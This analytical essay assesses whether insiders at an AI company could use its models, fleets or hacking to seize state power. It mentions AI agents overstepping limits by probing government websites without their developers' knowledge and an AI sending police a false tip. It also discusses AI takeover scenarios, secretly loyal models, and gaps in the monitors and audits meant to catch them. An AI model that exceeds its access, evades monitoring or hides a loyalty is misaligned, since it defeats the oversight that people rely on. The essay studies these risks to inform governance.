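| Tesla cars | Nearly 9 million sold | The same, but most have a driver who can brake | Transport, if an update stopped cars from starting |
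| Amazon's warehouse robots | Over 1 million (mid-2025) | Almost none, because they can't leave the building | Deliveries |
| Tesla's humanoid robots | About 150 shipped in 2025 | Very little at present | Almost nothing |

Cars are the most dangerous machines in the table, because an insider who took over a fleet could kill many people with it. But that wouldn't let the insider govern. Cars can't arrest officials or guard government buildings. People would also disable the rest of the fleet as soon as they understood what was happening, and they wouldn't need special equipment to do it. During protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, a crowd set several Waymo cars on fire.

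Blocking roads is easier. When a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped at junctions and unintentionally held up traffic. If four cars can block a junction, 3,600 could block 900, or about 60 in each of the 15 cities where Waymo operates. This could delay police or soldiers for an hour or two before tow trucks cleared the roads, which might matter if other people were carrying out a coup.

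Humanoid robots could eventually do more, since they can open doors and carry things, including weapons. Tesla's 150 robots equal 0.5% of an army of 30,000, and each would need a lot of charging and repair. A company that made a million a year would have far more robots than that army has soldiers. Musk's pay plan rewards him for delivering a million in total, so Tesla already has an innocent reason to build them.

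### California and Waymo

On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Three Waymo cars had entered a construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department had already tried corrective measures and restrictions. Waymo said nobody was hurt at the construction site and that it was working with the state to resume freeway driving.

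California's DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways by adding a restriction to its permits for commercial service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). The DMV didn't have to win a lawsuit or seize a car. The restriction stays until Waymo fixes the problems. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo also stopped using freeways in every other state, although California's order didn't require it. Waymo had offered freeway rides in only five areas, and its cars kept operating on city streets.

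The order is good evidence that a regulator can quickly restrict a fleet whose owner wants to stay in business. Waymo needs permits to charge for rides, and its parent, Alphabet, has much more to lose than a few freeway routes. The order is weaker evidence about an insider who no longer cares about permits, because losing a permit doesn't physically stop a car. The police would have to do that by closing roads or occupying the depots where the cars recharge.

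Starlink is much harder for most governments to restrict. They can ban its terminals or freeze its local accounts, as Brazil did, but they can't reach the satellites. Ukraine couldn't even threaten a ban, because it needed the service more than SpaceX needed Ukraine. The United States licenses SpaceX's launches and radio frequencies and could send officials to its control centres. That gives it roughly the same power over Starlink that California has over Waymo, but to use that power it would have to be willing to lose its own Starlink service.

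## Coercive force

Coercive force is the organised ability to compel people by violence or arrest, and armies and police hold most of it. If the United States sent officials to SpaceX's control centres, armed police could go with them, and SpaceX couldn't lawfully keep them out. Owning satellites and a popular chatbot wouldn't help the company much in resisting them.

### The arrest of Pavel Durov

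In August 2024 French police arrested Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging app Telegram, near Paris. Telegram had more than 900 million users, and Durov controlled it about as completely as Musk controls SpaceX. Judges released him on €5 million bail but made him report to the police twice a week and wouldn't let him leave France. Within a month Telegram said it would give the authorities the phone numbers and IP addresses of suspected criminals if they made a valid legal request.

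A rich company could hire more guards than the number of officers France sent, but guards who fought the police would be committing a crime, and more police would come. The state also has courts, and a company can't give strangers the kind of orders a court can. If a court orders a bank to freeze an account, the bank obeys without police present, because it expects its own staff, other banks and eventually the police to follow the order too.

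An AI company cannot protect its executives from arrest, because they all live in countries with police forces. Someone who controls the police and prosecutors can prevent the arrest of people plotting a power grab, which may be what plotters need most.

### What soldiers expect of one another

The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* that a military coup is a contest over what soldiers think other soldiers will do. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, explains the theory in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. Few soldiers want to fight their own colleagues. Most try to be on the winning side, so the plotters have to convince them that the coup has already succeeded.

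Suppose an officer who joins a coup gains 1 point if it succeeds and loses 4 if it fails. An officer who stays loyal loses 1 point if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. If the chance of success is *p*, joining is worth *p* − 4(1 − *p*) and staying loyal is worth −*p*, so joining is better when *p* is above two-thirds. If every officer puts the chance at 50%, they all stay loyal and the coup fails. If a convincing broadcast raises their estimate to 80%, they all join and the coup succeeds, although nobody's opinion of the government has changed.

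This is why plotters seize radio stations. Davidson describes another tactic from the book, in which the plotters call the senior commanders together, announce that everyone present has agreed to a coup, and see whether anyone objects. A tenth of an army can win this way even if most of the others prefer the old government, as long as they don't know that their colleagues do too.

The government can use the same method. On 15 July 2016, plotters in Turkey made a state television presenter read their statement. President Erdoğan then appeared on a private channel by video call and told his supporters to go into the streets. Senior commanders denounced the coup, and by morning it had failed.

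An insider who could have blocked that call, or sent soldiers false reports about other units, might have helped the plotters. Control of communications can make a small force look bigger, but the insider still needs that force, because a chief executive who claims to have the army's support won't be believed unless part of the army is visibly on their side.

Robot soldiers would change Singh's theory more. They wouldn't join a side because it seemed likely to win, so the outcome would depend on whose orders they followed. Davidson thinks current law might allow them to be programmed to obey the head of state. He adds that a plotter might need the secret loyalty of only 10% of them if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. But robots that reliably refused illegal orders could be harder to win over than people, because no broadcast would persuade them to join the likely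 winner. For now, armies consist of people, and Singh's theory describes them well.

### Two restrictions on Claude

The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is the best recent test of whether an AI company and a government can compel each other. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

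In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted Claude for its GenAI.mil platform and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law didn't account for what AI could do with surveillance.

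Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic had expected officials to call it in real time if they needed an exception. He saw this as a company claiming a role in military decisions. He was also alarmed when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

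On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies prioritise defence orders, to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The court later noted that the first threat treated Claude as a danger and the second treated it as essential to national security.

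Amodei refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help with the change. About an hour later Hegseth banned military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", but required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

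Taken literally, Hegseth's ban would have covered Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell to the Pentagon and also rent Anthropic much of its computing. It could have done far more damage than the loss of a $200 million contract. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about working with it, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

The Pentagon kept negotiating after Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a risk on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

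### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon had used two laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March.

| | Section 3252, from a 2010 law | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a risk | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its use |
| Court | Judge Rita Lin, in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
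| Early ruling | Blocked the measures on 26 March | Refused to suspend the label on 8 April |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, on 27 August | For the Pentagon, by 2 to 1, on 25 September |

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violated the First Amendment, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also ruled that Hegseth had no power to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic. But she accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.

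The judges in Washington were more reluctant to interfere. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, in April they weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against managing the Pentagon's AI supply during an active military conflict. In September they ruled that Anthropic's motives didn't matter. They noted that even if Anthropic couldn't switch off a copy of Claude, it shaped each new version through training, and the Pentagon couldn't use old versions forever.

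Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that she thought Congress meant to stop deception and sabotage, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same threat if it refused a demand.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, argues that the court will probably agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court decides otherwise, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and stop contractors from using it in military work.

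### Who could compel whom

The Pentagon didn't get Claude without restrictions, as it had originally wanted, and Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer. But the Pentagon could hurt Anthropic in ways that Anthropic couldn't match. Anthropic's only real leverage was refusing to sign. It couldn't switch off the copies of Claude the Pentagon already had, and it offered to help with the handover.

The government didn't use its strongest powers, either. Hegseth never invoked the Defense Production Act, so it is still unclear whether the Act could force a company to retrain a model. Nobody prosecuted Amodei or seized Anthropic's computers. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) describes officials defending the blacklisting in May while working out how to adopt Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful model at the time. A better model seems to give its maker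 some bargaining power, even with a government that has just called the company a threat.

Anthropic's best protection was Lin's court, which is itself part of the state. It got that protection because it had refused openly and the law was arguably on its side. An insider planning a power grab couldn't ask a judge for help against the police, but an honest company that refuses a president's unlawful request might badly need a judge's help. If the September ruling stands, a president could use the 2018 law to threaten such a company, although the company could argue that its case was different because the request was unlawful.

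### Steckler's case against a takeover

In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026), Jake Steckler, a former US Army company commander, argues that seizing armed force is much harder than people who worry about AI tend to assume. He describes three ways a rogue AI might do it: taking over the military's weapons, building its own, or getting political and military leaders to order their forces not to fight.

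Steckler doubts that the military will give AI enough control of its forces for a power grab. The United States has over two million troops and about 750 bases abroad. People physically guard and operate most of the military's equipment, which generally isn't connected to the internet. Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He says AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even if they had controlled the whole internet and the power grid.

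The military also changes slowly. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the system for commanding nuclear forces used floppy disks until 2019. Steckler thinks AI might overcome any one obstacle but is unlikely to overcome all of them.

His argument is about rogue AI, so only some of it applies to a company insider.

| Obstacle for a rogue AI | Does it also stop an insider? |
|---|---|
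| It would have to want power | No, since some people do |
| People guard and operate most weapons | Yes, just as much |
| The military adopts new technology slowly | Mostly, although a supplier can lobby for faster adoption |
| Making weapons takes factories and time | Partly, since a company can legally own factories and hire staff |
| Leaders would have to tell their forces not to fight | Partly, since a person can offer them money and jobs |

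The second row is the most important, because owning an AI company doesn't get anyone past armed guards. The third row is less certain, because armies that change slowly in peacetime can change quickly in a war. Ukraine made a few thousand drones in 2022 and more than two million in 2024. But people still flew most of them, so an insider would have needed the pilots too.

Steckler's point about combining obstacles is right for any single plan, but a plotter can choose among several. If each of his three routes needed four steps with a 50% chance each, each route would have about a 6% chance of working. If the routes were independent and someone could try them all, the chance that at least one worked would be about 18%. In practice, a failed attempt would probably end in arrest, so the 6% figure is more realistic.

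### An army that needs its supplier

One reply to Steckler is that armies may come to depend on one company's models. Pistillo and colleagues describe how far this dependence has progressed in the United States. AI models run on classified networks, Pentagon staff have built agents that can work with the department's most sensitive unclassified data, and models reportedly help identify and rank targets in live operations.

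The Pentagon does depend on its AI suppliers, but its move away from Claude showed that it can replace one within months. Some targeting might be slower or worse in the meantime, though troops would keep their weapons.

The danger would be much greater in Cotra's scenario, where one company's AI is far ahead. An army that refused the company's terms would fall behind its enemies, which might frighten ministers more than a shutdown would. But the insider could command the army only if autonomous weapons did much of its fighting and their secret loyalty to the insider had survived the army's tests.

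### From a design to a weapon

AI could also help a company develop its own weapons, so that it would not have to get past the soldiers guarding the army's. But designing a weapon often costs less than producing it. Most of the roughly $2 billion that the United States spent on the Manhattan Project went on plants to make uranium and plutonium, not on designing the bombs. Even if a company finished an excellent design in a week, it would still have to obtain materials, build and test the weapon, and find people or robots to use it, and the police could inspect its factory in the meantime.

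Some weapons might need much less industry than a nuclear bomb, and capable robots could build them without human witnesses. A weapon frightening enough to stop the police from making an arrest would give an insider the protection that Durov lacked, even if the insider couldn't match the whole US military. This reply depends more than the others on how good AI becomes.

But a frightening weapon, like a threat to withdraw a model, could stop a government from acting without giving its owner a way to govern. Officials might obey the owner, or they might wait because they expect the army to win eventually.

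### Borrowing the state's soldiers

The most convincing reply is that a small group wouldn't need an army if it ruled through the existing state. Davidson says mature democracies have resisted military coups well, but have been less successful at stopping elected leaders who gradually remove the limits on their own power. Stead and Hobbs point out that generals and officials might turn against such a leader, but would be less able to stop one if loyal AI replaced them.

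Hugo Chávez's rise in Venezuela shows how much holding public office can help someone take power. In 1992, as a lieutenant colonel, he tried to seize power with rebel soldiers and went to prison for two years. In 1998 he won the presidency, which gave him lawful command of the whole army. Over the following years he and his allies took control of the courts and other institutions that could have restrained him.

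In April 2002 some of Hugo Chávez's generals removed him as president of Venezuela and installed Pedro Carmona, the head of the country's main business federation. Carmona dissolved the legislature and the Supreme Court. Officers who had supported the change began to abandon him, large crowds demanded Chávez's return, and Chávez was back in office within about two days. Carmona's position was much like that of a chief executive who relies on someone else's army. The soldiers had no particular reason to obey him once they no longer expected other soldiers to.

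An AI company insider who wants to rule through the state doesn't need to build an army, but must win the office that commands one or control the person who holds it. Winning office is slow and public, and an insider who became president would command the army because of the office, as any other winner would. Controlling a president through money, secrets or a disloyal AI adviser would be quicker, but the president could order the insider's arrest on finding out.

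### A company with 200,000 soldiers

The English East India Company is the main historical exception, a business that conquered a large part of India with its own troops. Queen Elizabeth I gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia in 1600. Later charters let it keep forts and soldiers, hold courts, and make war on non-Christian rulers. By the early nineteenth century it had about 200,000 soldiers.

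The company's most famous victory, at Plassey in 1757, fits Singh's theory well. About 3,000 men under Robert Clive faced perhaps 50,000 under the ruler of Bengal. Clive had made a secret deal with one of the ruler's commanders, Mir Jafar, who kept his troops out of the battle and became the new ruler. In 1765 the Mughal emperor gave the company the right to collect Bengal's taxes, which paid for more soldiers.

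The charter made the company's army legal in England, so its officers could fight in India without fearing prison when they came home. A letter to London took around six months, so a war could be over before the directors heard it had started. The British state also provided Royal Navy ships and some of the king's soldiers.

The company never controlled Britain in the same way. It had friends and shareholders in Parliament, but when it ran short of money in 1772, it had to ask the government for a loan. Parliament tightened its supervision of the company the next year. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, Parliament transferred the company's territories and army to the Crown.

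All 50 US states prohibit private armies in some form, and the federal government would learn within minutes if an AI company fought a battle in California. The nearest modern parallel to a company with its own army is Russia's Wagner Group, which had tens of thousands of fighters because the Russian state paid and armed them. In June 2023 its leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, sent a column towards Moscow. Although few soldiers tried to stop it, few joined, and he called it off within a day and died in a plane crash two months later.

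The East India Company's history is more worrying for a weak country that an AI company's home government doesn't care to protect. Even there, the AI company would need local soldiers, as Clive did, and its home government's permission to command them.

### What hackers can't hold

Hacking is the closest thing to force that an AI company already has. A very capable model can find flaws in software, and insiders can use it before anyone else. Anthropic briefed US officials on Mythos before releasing it outside the company, then gave selected organisations access so that they could fix their systems. An insider with bad intentions could have kept such a model secret and used it to look for weaknesses in the government's networks.

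Hackers can disrupt communications, payments, fuel deliveries and records, but they can't arrest people or occupy buildings by hacking. About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems, some of which the Ukrainian army used. Ukraine found other ways to communicate, and Russia still had to send soldiers to take Kyiv, which they failed to do. Hackers also tend to lose their access as defenders repair or disconnect the affected machines.

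A cyberattack would be most useful in the first few hours of a coup. By cutting off phones and television, it could stop loyal officers from finding out that most of their colleagues were also loyal. This would help plotters who already had soldiers in the streets. Without those soldiers, the attack would confuse officers for a night but would not put a new government in place, and ministers without working phones could still drive to the nearest barracks.

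## Scrutiny of large companies

Insiders who wanted to begin a coup with a cyberattack would need months to prepare, and would have to do so at one of the most closely watched businesses in the world. The company's size gives them money, data centres and users, but it also means that auditors, regulators, shareholders, reporters, rivals and thousands of employees are watching. Almost nobody watches a rogue group except the company that rents it servers, so being an insider is partly a handicap if the scrutiny of large companies works.

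### Wirecard

People monitoring a company can notice something odd but not understand it, or understand it but be unable to stop it. The German payments company Wirecard had auditors, a supervisory board and a place in the country's leading share index. In early 2019 the Financial Times published evidence of false accounting at the company. Germany's financial regulator responded by banning bets against Wirecard's shares for two months and filing a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's reporters. Wirecard collapsed in June 2020, after its auditors finally refused to sign the accounts and it admitted that €1.9 billion on its books probably didn't exist.

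The reporters had seen and understood Wirecard's fraud, but the regulator, which could have acted, thought the reporters were the problem. A plot inside an AI company could be harder to recognise, because it might never leave money missing from the accounts.

### What investors learn

Anthropic's voting rules, spending commitments and supplier contracts became public because it wanted to sell shares. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that about 80 of the 261 pages in Anthropic's prospectus covered risks, including existential ones. A listed company in the US must also tell investors about a hack within four business days of deciding that it is serious enough to matter to them.

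OpenAI isn't listed on a stock exchange, so it publishes less than listed companies do. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to judge how well a company is governed when it doesn't have to make much public.

Securities law is meant to protect investors, so it mostly covers facts that affect what the shares are worth. An executive who secretly used 1% of Anthropic's computing power for a quarter could run thousands of AI workers, but the cost would barely change the company's financial results.

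### A hundred days

In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI and Anthropic reached external computer systems in ways the companies had not intended. How long the companies took to find out is a rough measure of how well they monitor their own machines.

In June, agents made more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website in one day. Outside researchers told the department about an attempted intrusion 100 days later. Cable, Chiu and colleagues had found the traces in a public web archive (*AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, 2026). The department said it had noticed no effect on its services.

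OpenAI's agents had also visited other federal websites without the company's knowledge, according to Elliott and Huo (2026), *OpenAI says its AI agents probed federal websites without the company's knowledge*. Görgen credits the research lab Transluce with finding this activity. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* describes OpenAI's disclosure as part of its own review. Both accounts can be right, since OpenAI was already looking into its agents' behaviour when it confirmed the visits.

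The Australian government heard about a June intrusion at least ten weeks after it happened. According to Görgen, OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August and told the government on 10 September through a public mailbox. The company left the case off a list of incidents it published a few days later.

These agents weren't trying very hard to hide, and they left traces on other people's computers. An insider who used a model only on the company's own machines would leave no traces for outside researchers to find.

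### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has seen much more of a company's internal work. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff examined Anthropic's data on training, staffing and internal models and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). This took the equivalent of two and a half people working full time. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

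METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR tentatively estimated that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Cotra's scenario depends on this kind of acceleration, so the finding is a useful warning.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a believable commercial reason, but it means the public can't check that evidence. METR had kept the right to disclose redactions, so readers at least know that evidence is missing.

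METR's access also revealed a gap between Anthropic's public and private accounts. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic's public August report described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and it thought the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

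METR can criticise a company but can't give it orders. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR takes no payment for such work, but its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* acknowledges that it needs companies to give it access and free use of their models. A company with something to hide could stop inviting METR to review its work.

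Congress could scrutinize an AI company without being invited to. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could give legislators the full report.

### Employees who spoke up

Employees see more of a company than any visitor does, and many have spoken publicly. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left OpenAI and called its culture "broken".

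These warnings drew a lot of attention, but they were about dangerous AI and careless companies. None of the people who gave them accused an executive of planning to seize power. That is mildly reassuring, though a careful executive with such a plan would hide the evidence from them.

Warnings from employees can also fail to get a problem fixed. According to a New York Times report cited by Görgen, OpenAI employees told management that new models weren't being monitored properly during tests. They were told that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. Months later, OpenAI's agents hacked another AI company during the summer's incidents.

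The law protects some employees better than others. California's SB 53 covers staff who report a catastrophic danger if their job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer who schedules computing jobs and notices a strange one probably isn't covered, and would have to rely on ordinary state law. That law protects people who report a suspected crime, but it is less help to someone who has only a vague worry about a job with a routine name like "evaluation 47".

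Having many employees makes a plot much more likely to be reported. Suppose each person who sees a trace of the plot has a 1% chance of recognising and reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports it is about 87% with 200 such people and about 10% with ten. If AI replaces most of a company's engineers, the company will lose much of this protection while looking just as large from outside.

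### Subpoenas and fines

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an investigation that began in summer 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Sends Civil Investigative Demands to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) cites Axios as reporting that each subpoena is more than 50 pages long. The FTC reportedly wants documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. It also reportedly plans to make senior executives testify.

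Unlike METR, the FTC can go to court if a company refuses to hand over documents. It looks for unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers, which could include a chief executive secretly reading users' chats after the company promised that nobody would. But an executive who borrowed computing time might not have deceived any consumer.

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand documents, evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their sale. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, 3% would be about $2 billion. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month.

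The Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on sale, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the companies' internal tests. If they are right, it might also cover an insider's private use of an unreleased model.

### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The accord had no deadlines until December, when the White House published the ones below (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

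| What each company has promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| A safety monitoring team made up of its own staff | 31 December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| A public timetable for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent board members (a goal, not a firm promise) | 31 January 2027 |

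The promises are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. Their reports go to a committee of the company's board, and Görgen points out that no public authority receives them. At SpaceX, Musk can choose every director, so an auditor who suspected him would report to people he had picked.

The administration has sometimes sounded stricter. In October, Anthropic disclosed incidents including one in which its AI sent the Philadelphia police a false homicide tip. The White House replied that reporting such incidents and repairing the harm were "not optional" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*). The administration has also considered making the accord binding (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

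The task force that oversees the accord is part of the executive branch. Its vice-chairs include Emil Michael, who negotiated against Anthropic for the Pentagon, and Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump chose to chair the FTC in 2025. People in those posts could be formidable opponents of a chief executive acting alone, but a president who was working with the chief executive might tell them to ignore what the company was doing.

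### Checks designed for disloyal machines

Most outside checks test whether an AI system does things that nobody at the company wants. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the accord's technical controls are meant to stop models from getting into systems "in unexpected ways". METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers' wishes.

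METR also sent a staff member to spend three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents. It later did the same at OpenAI with help from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Both exercises found new weaknesses. None of the reviews METR lists for 2025 and 2026 is about an executive misusing a model.

An AI could pass a test for disobedience while following a chief executive's instructions to help plan a coup. Existing checks might still catch some misuse by accident.

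| Misuse | Who might notice now | What they would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Diverted computing time | Staff who share the chips, or a visitor like METR who sees how the company divides its computing | A modest job with a believable label |
| An altered model | Testers before release | A loyalty that appears only in rare situations |
| Private use of user data | Staff who check access logs, or the FTC | Searches by someone who is allowed to search |

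The situation in the last row has happened at Ring, which makes doorbell cameras and belongs to Amazon. According to the FTC, in 2017 an employee watched thousands of private recordings of female customers over several months. A colleague noticed and told a supervisor, who at first thought this much viewing was normal for an engineer and took it seriously only after seeing that the man was choosing videos of "pretty girls". The company stopped the misuse long before the FTC brought its case in 2023.

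Auditors could also look for insiders without much more access. METR saw how Anthropic divided its training computing among kinds of work. An auditor with similar access could pick 50 large internal jobs at random and ask the engineers what each was for. If 2% of the jobs were false, the sample would have about a 64% chance of including at least one. The auditor would still have to realise that the engineer's explanation was a lie.

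### Speed against coalitions

Whether this scrutiny is enough depends on how fast the insider moves. *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, a post from August 2026, argues that a company or government becomes dominant only if it gains power faster than the actors it threatens can recognise the danger, join forces and act. Past that point, which the post calls "escape velocity", even all its opponents together can't restrain it.

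The first part of the argument is how much power the leader has and how quickly that power is growing. The second is how readily its opponents would unite and how strong they would be together. Rivals take time to put aside their quarrels, so they have a better chance against a leader whose power grows slowly. The post's examples include Napoleon, Nazi Germany and imperial Japan, which all expanded quickly before coalitions defeated them.

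Coalitions against a rising power can lose or form late. European states recognised the threat from Napoleon early and formed a series of coalitions, but he beat several of them. Nazi Germany delayed Soviet opposition by signing a pact with the Soviet Union in 1939, and the Soviets joined its enemies only after Germany invaded them. An AI company could similarly delay opposition by offering a worried government or rival a generous contract. Some of Anthropic's rivals already own part of it, so they would lose money by helping to bring it down.

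The post treats Anthropic as the most likely candidate because its annualised revenue grew from $9 billion to $47 billion in five months. It describes a price war started by Meta and the government's disputes with Anthropic as the first signs of a coalition. The price war could also be ordinary competition, and the disputes an ordinary argument over a contract.

One commenter thought a dominant company would be harder to stop than the post suggests, because copies of its AI could cooperate better than people or rival AIs can. The company might therefore avoid the clumsiness that usually comes with growth. The post's author agreed that a faster transition makes a dominant company more likely than a dominant government. But if OpenAI and Anthropic remain evenly matched, the author expects the winners to be people in the US government together with a few developers.

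### A fast case and a slow case

In the post's fast case, a company reaches tens of trillions of dollars in revenue in under four years. Todd says in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year. If it kept growing at that rate from $68 billion, it would reach $30 trillion, roughly the size of the US economy, in about two years and eight months. Investors would see ten or eleven quarterly reports before then. If the same increase took ten years, revenue would grow about 84% a year and investors would see 40 reports.

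However, revenue is not the same as power, and an insider may need far less revenue to seize power. The table uses invented but fairly cautious figures for how long opponents would take to stop a plot.

| Months needed to | Rogue group | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Notice something unusual | 12 | 3 |
| Understand it | 3 | 9 |
| Agree on a response | 2 | 6 |
| Carry it out | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 18 | 24 |

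People notice a large AI company much sooner than a secret group, but they take longer to stop it. A secret group with thousands of AI chips looks suspicious as soon as somebody finds it, and the police can raid it. A million chips are normal for a large AI company, which also has lawyers, customers who need its services, and politicians who value the jobs it provides.

If an insider needs 18 months, as in the fast case, opponents who notice the company in the third month would still finish six months too late. They would be 15 months too late if the company were as hard to notice as a rogue group, so its visibility helps, but not enough. If inspectors inside the company cut the time needed to understand the plot from nine months to two, the opponents would finish in month 17, one month before the insider. The accord would be too slow for this, since it allowed 93 days just to hire an auditor.

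The fast case is worse if the company doesn't release its best model. Customers, reporters and rivals judge a company mainly by what it sells, so they might see nothing unusual for months. Because METR measured Anthropic's internal models as well as its public ones, the exercise is worth repeating often and at every frontier AI company.

In the slow case, suppose the insider needs ten years. Opponents who need 24 months have eight years to spare, so the company's visibility hardly affects whether they have enough time. But it could affect their judgement, because each annual report would show only somewhat more revenue and government work than the last, and people might get used to a company that would have alarmed them if it had appeared overnight. Meanwhile, officials would come to depend on its products, so a response that takes six months in the first year might take three years by the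 eighth. Opponents would still have time if they started early, but they would have to act against a popular company that had not yet done anything obviously wrong.
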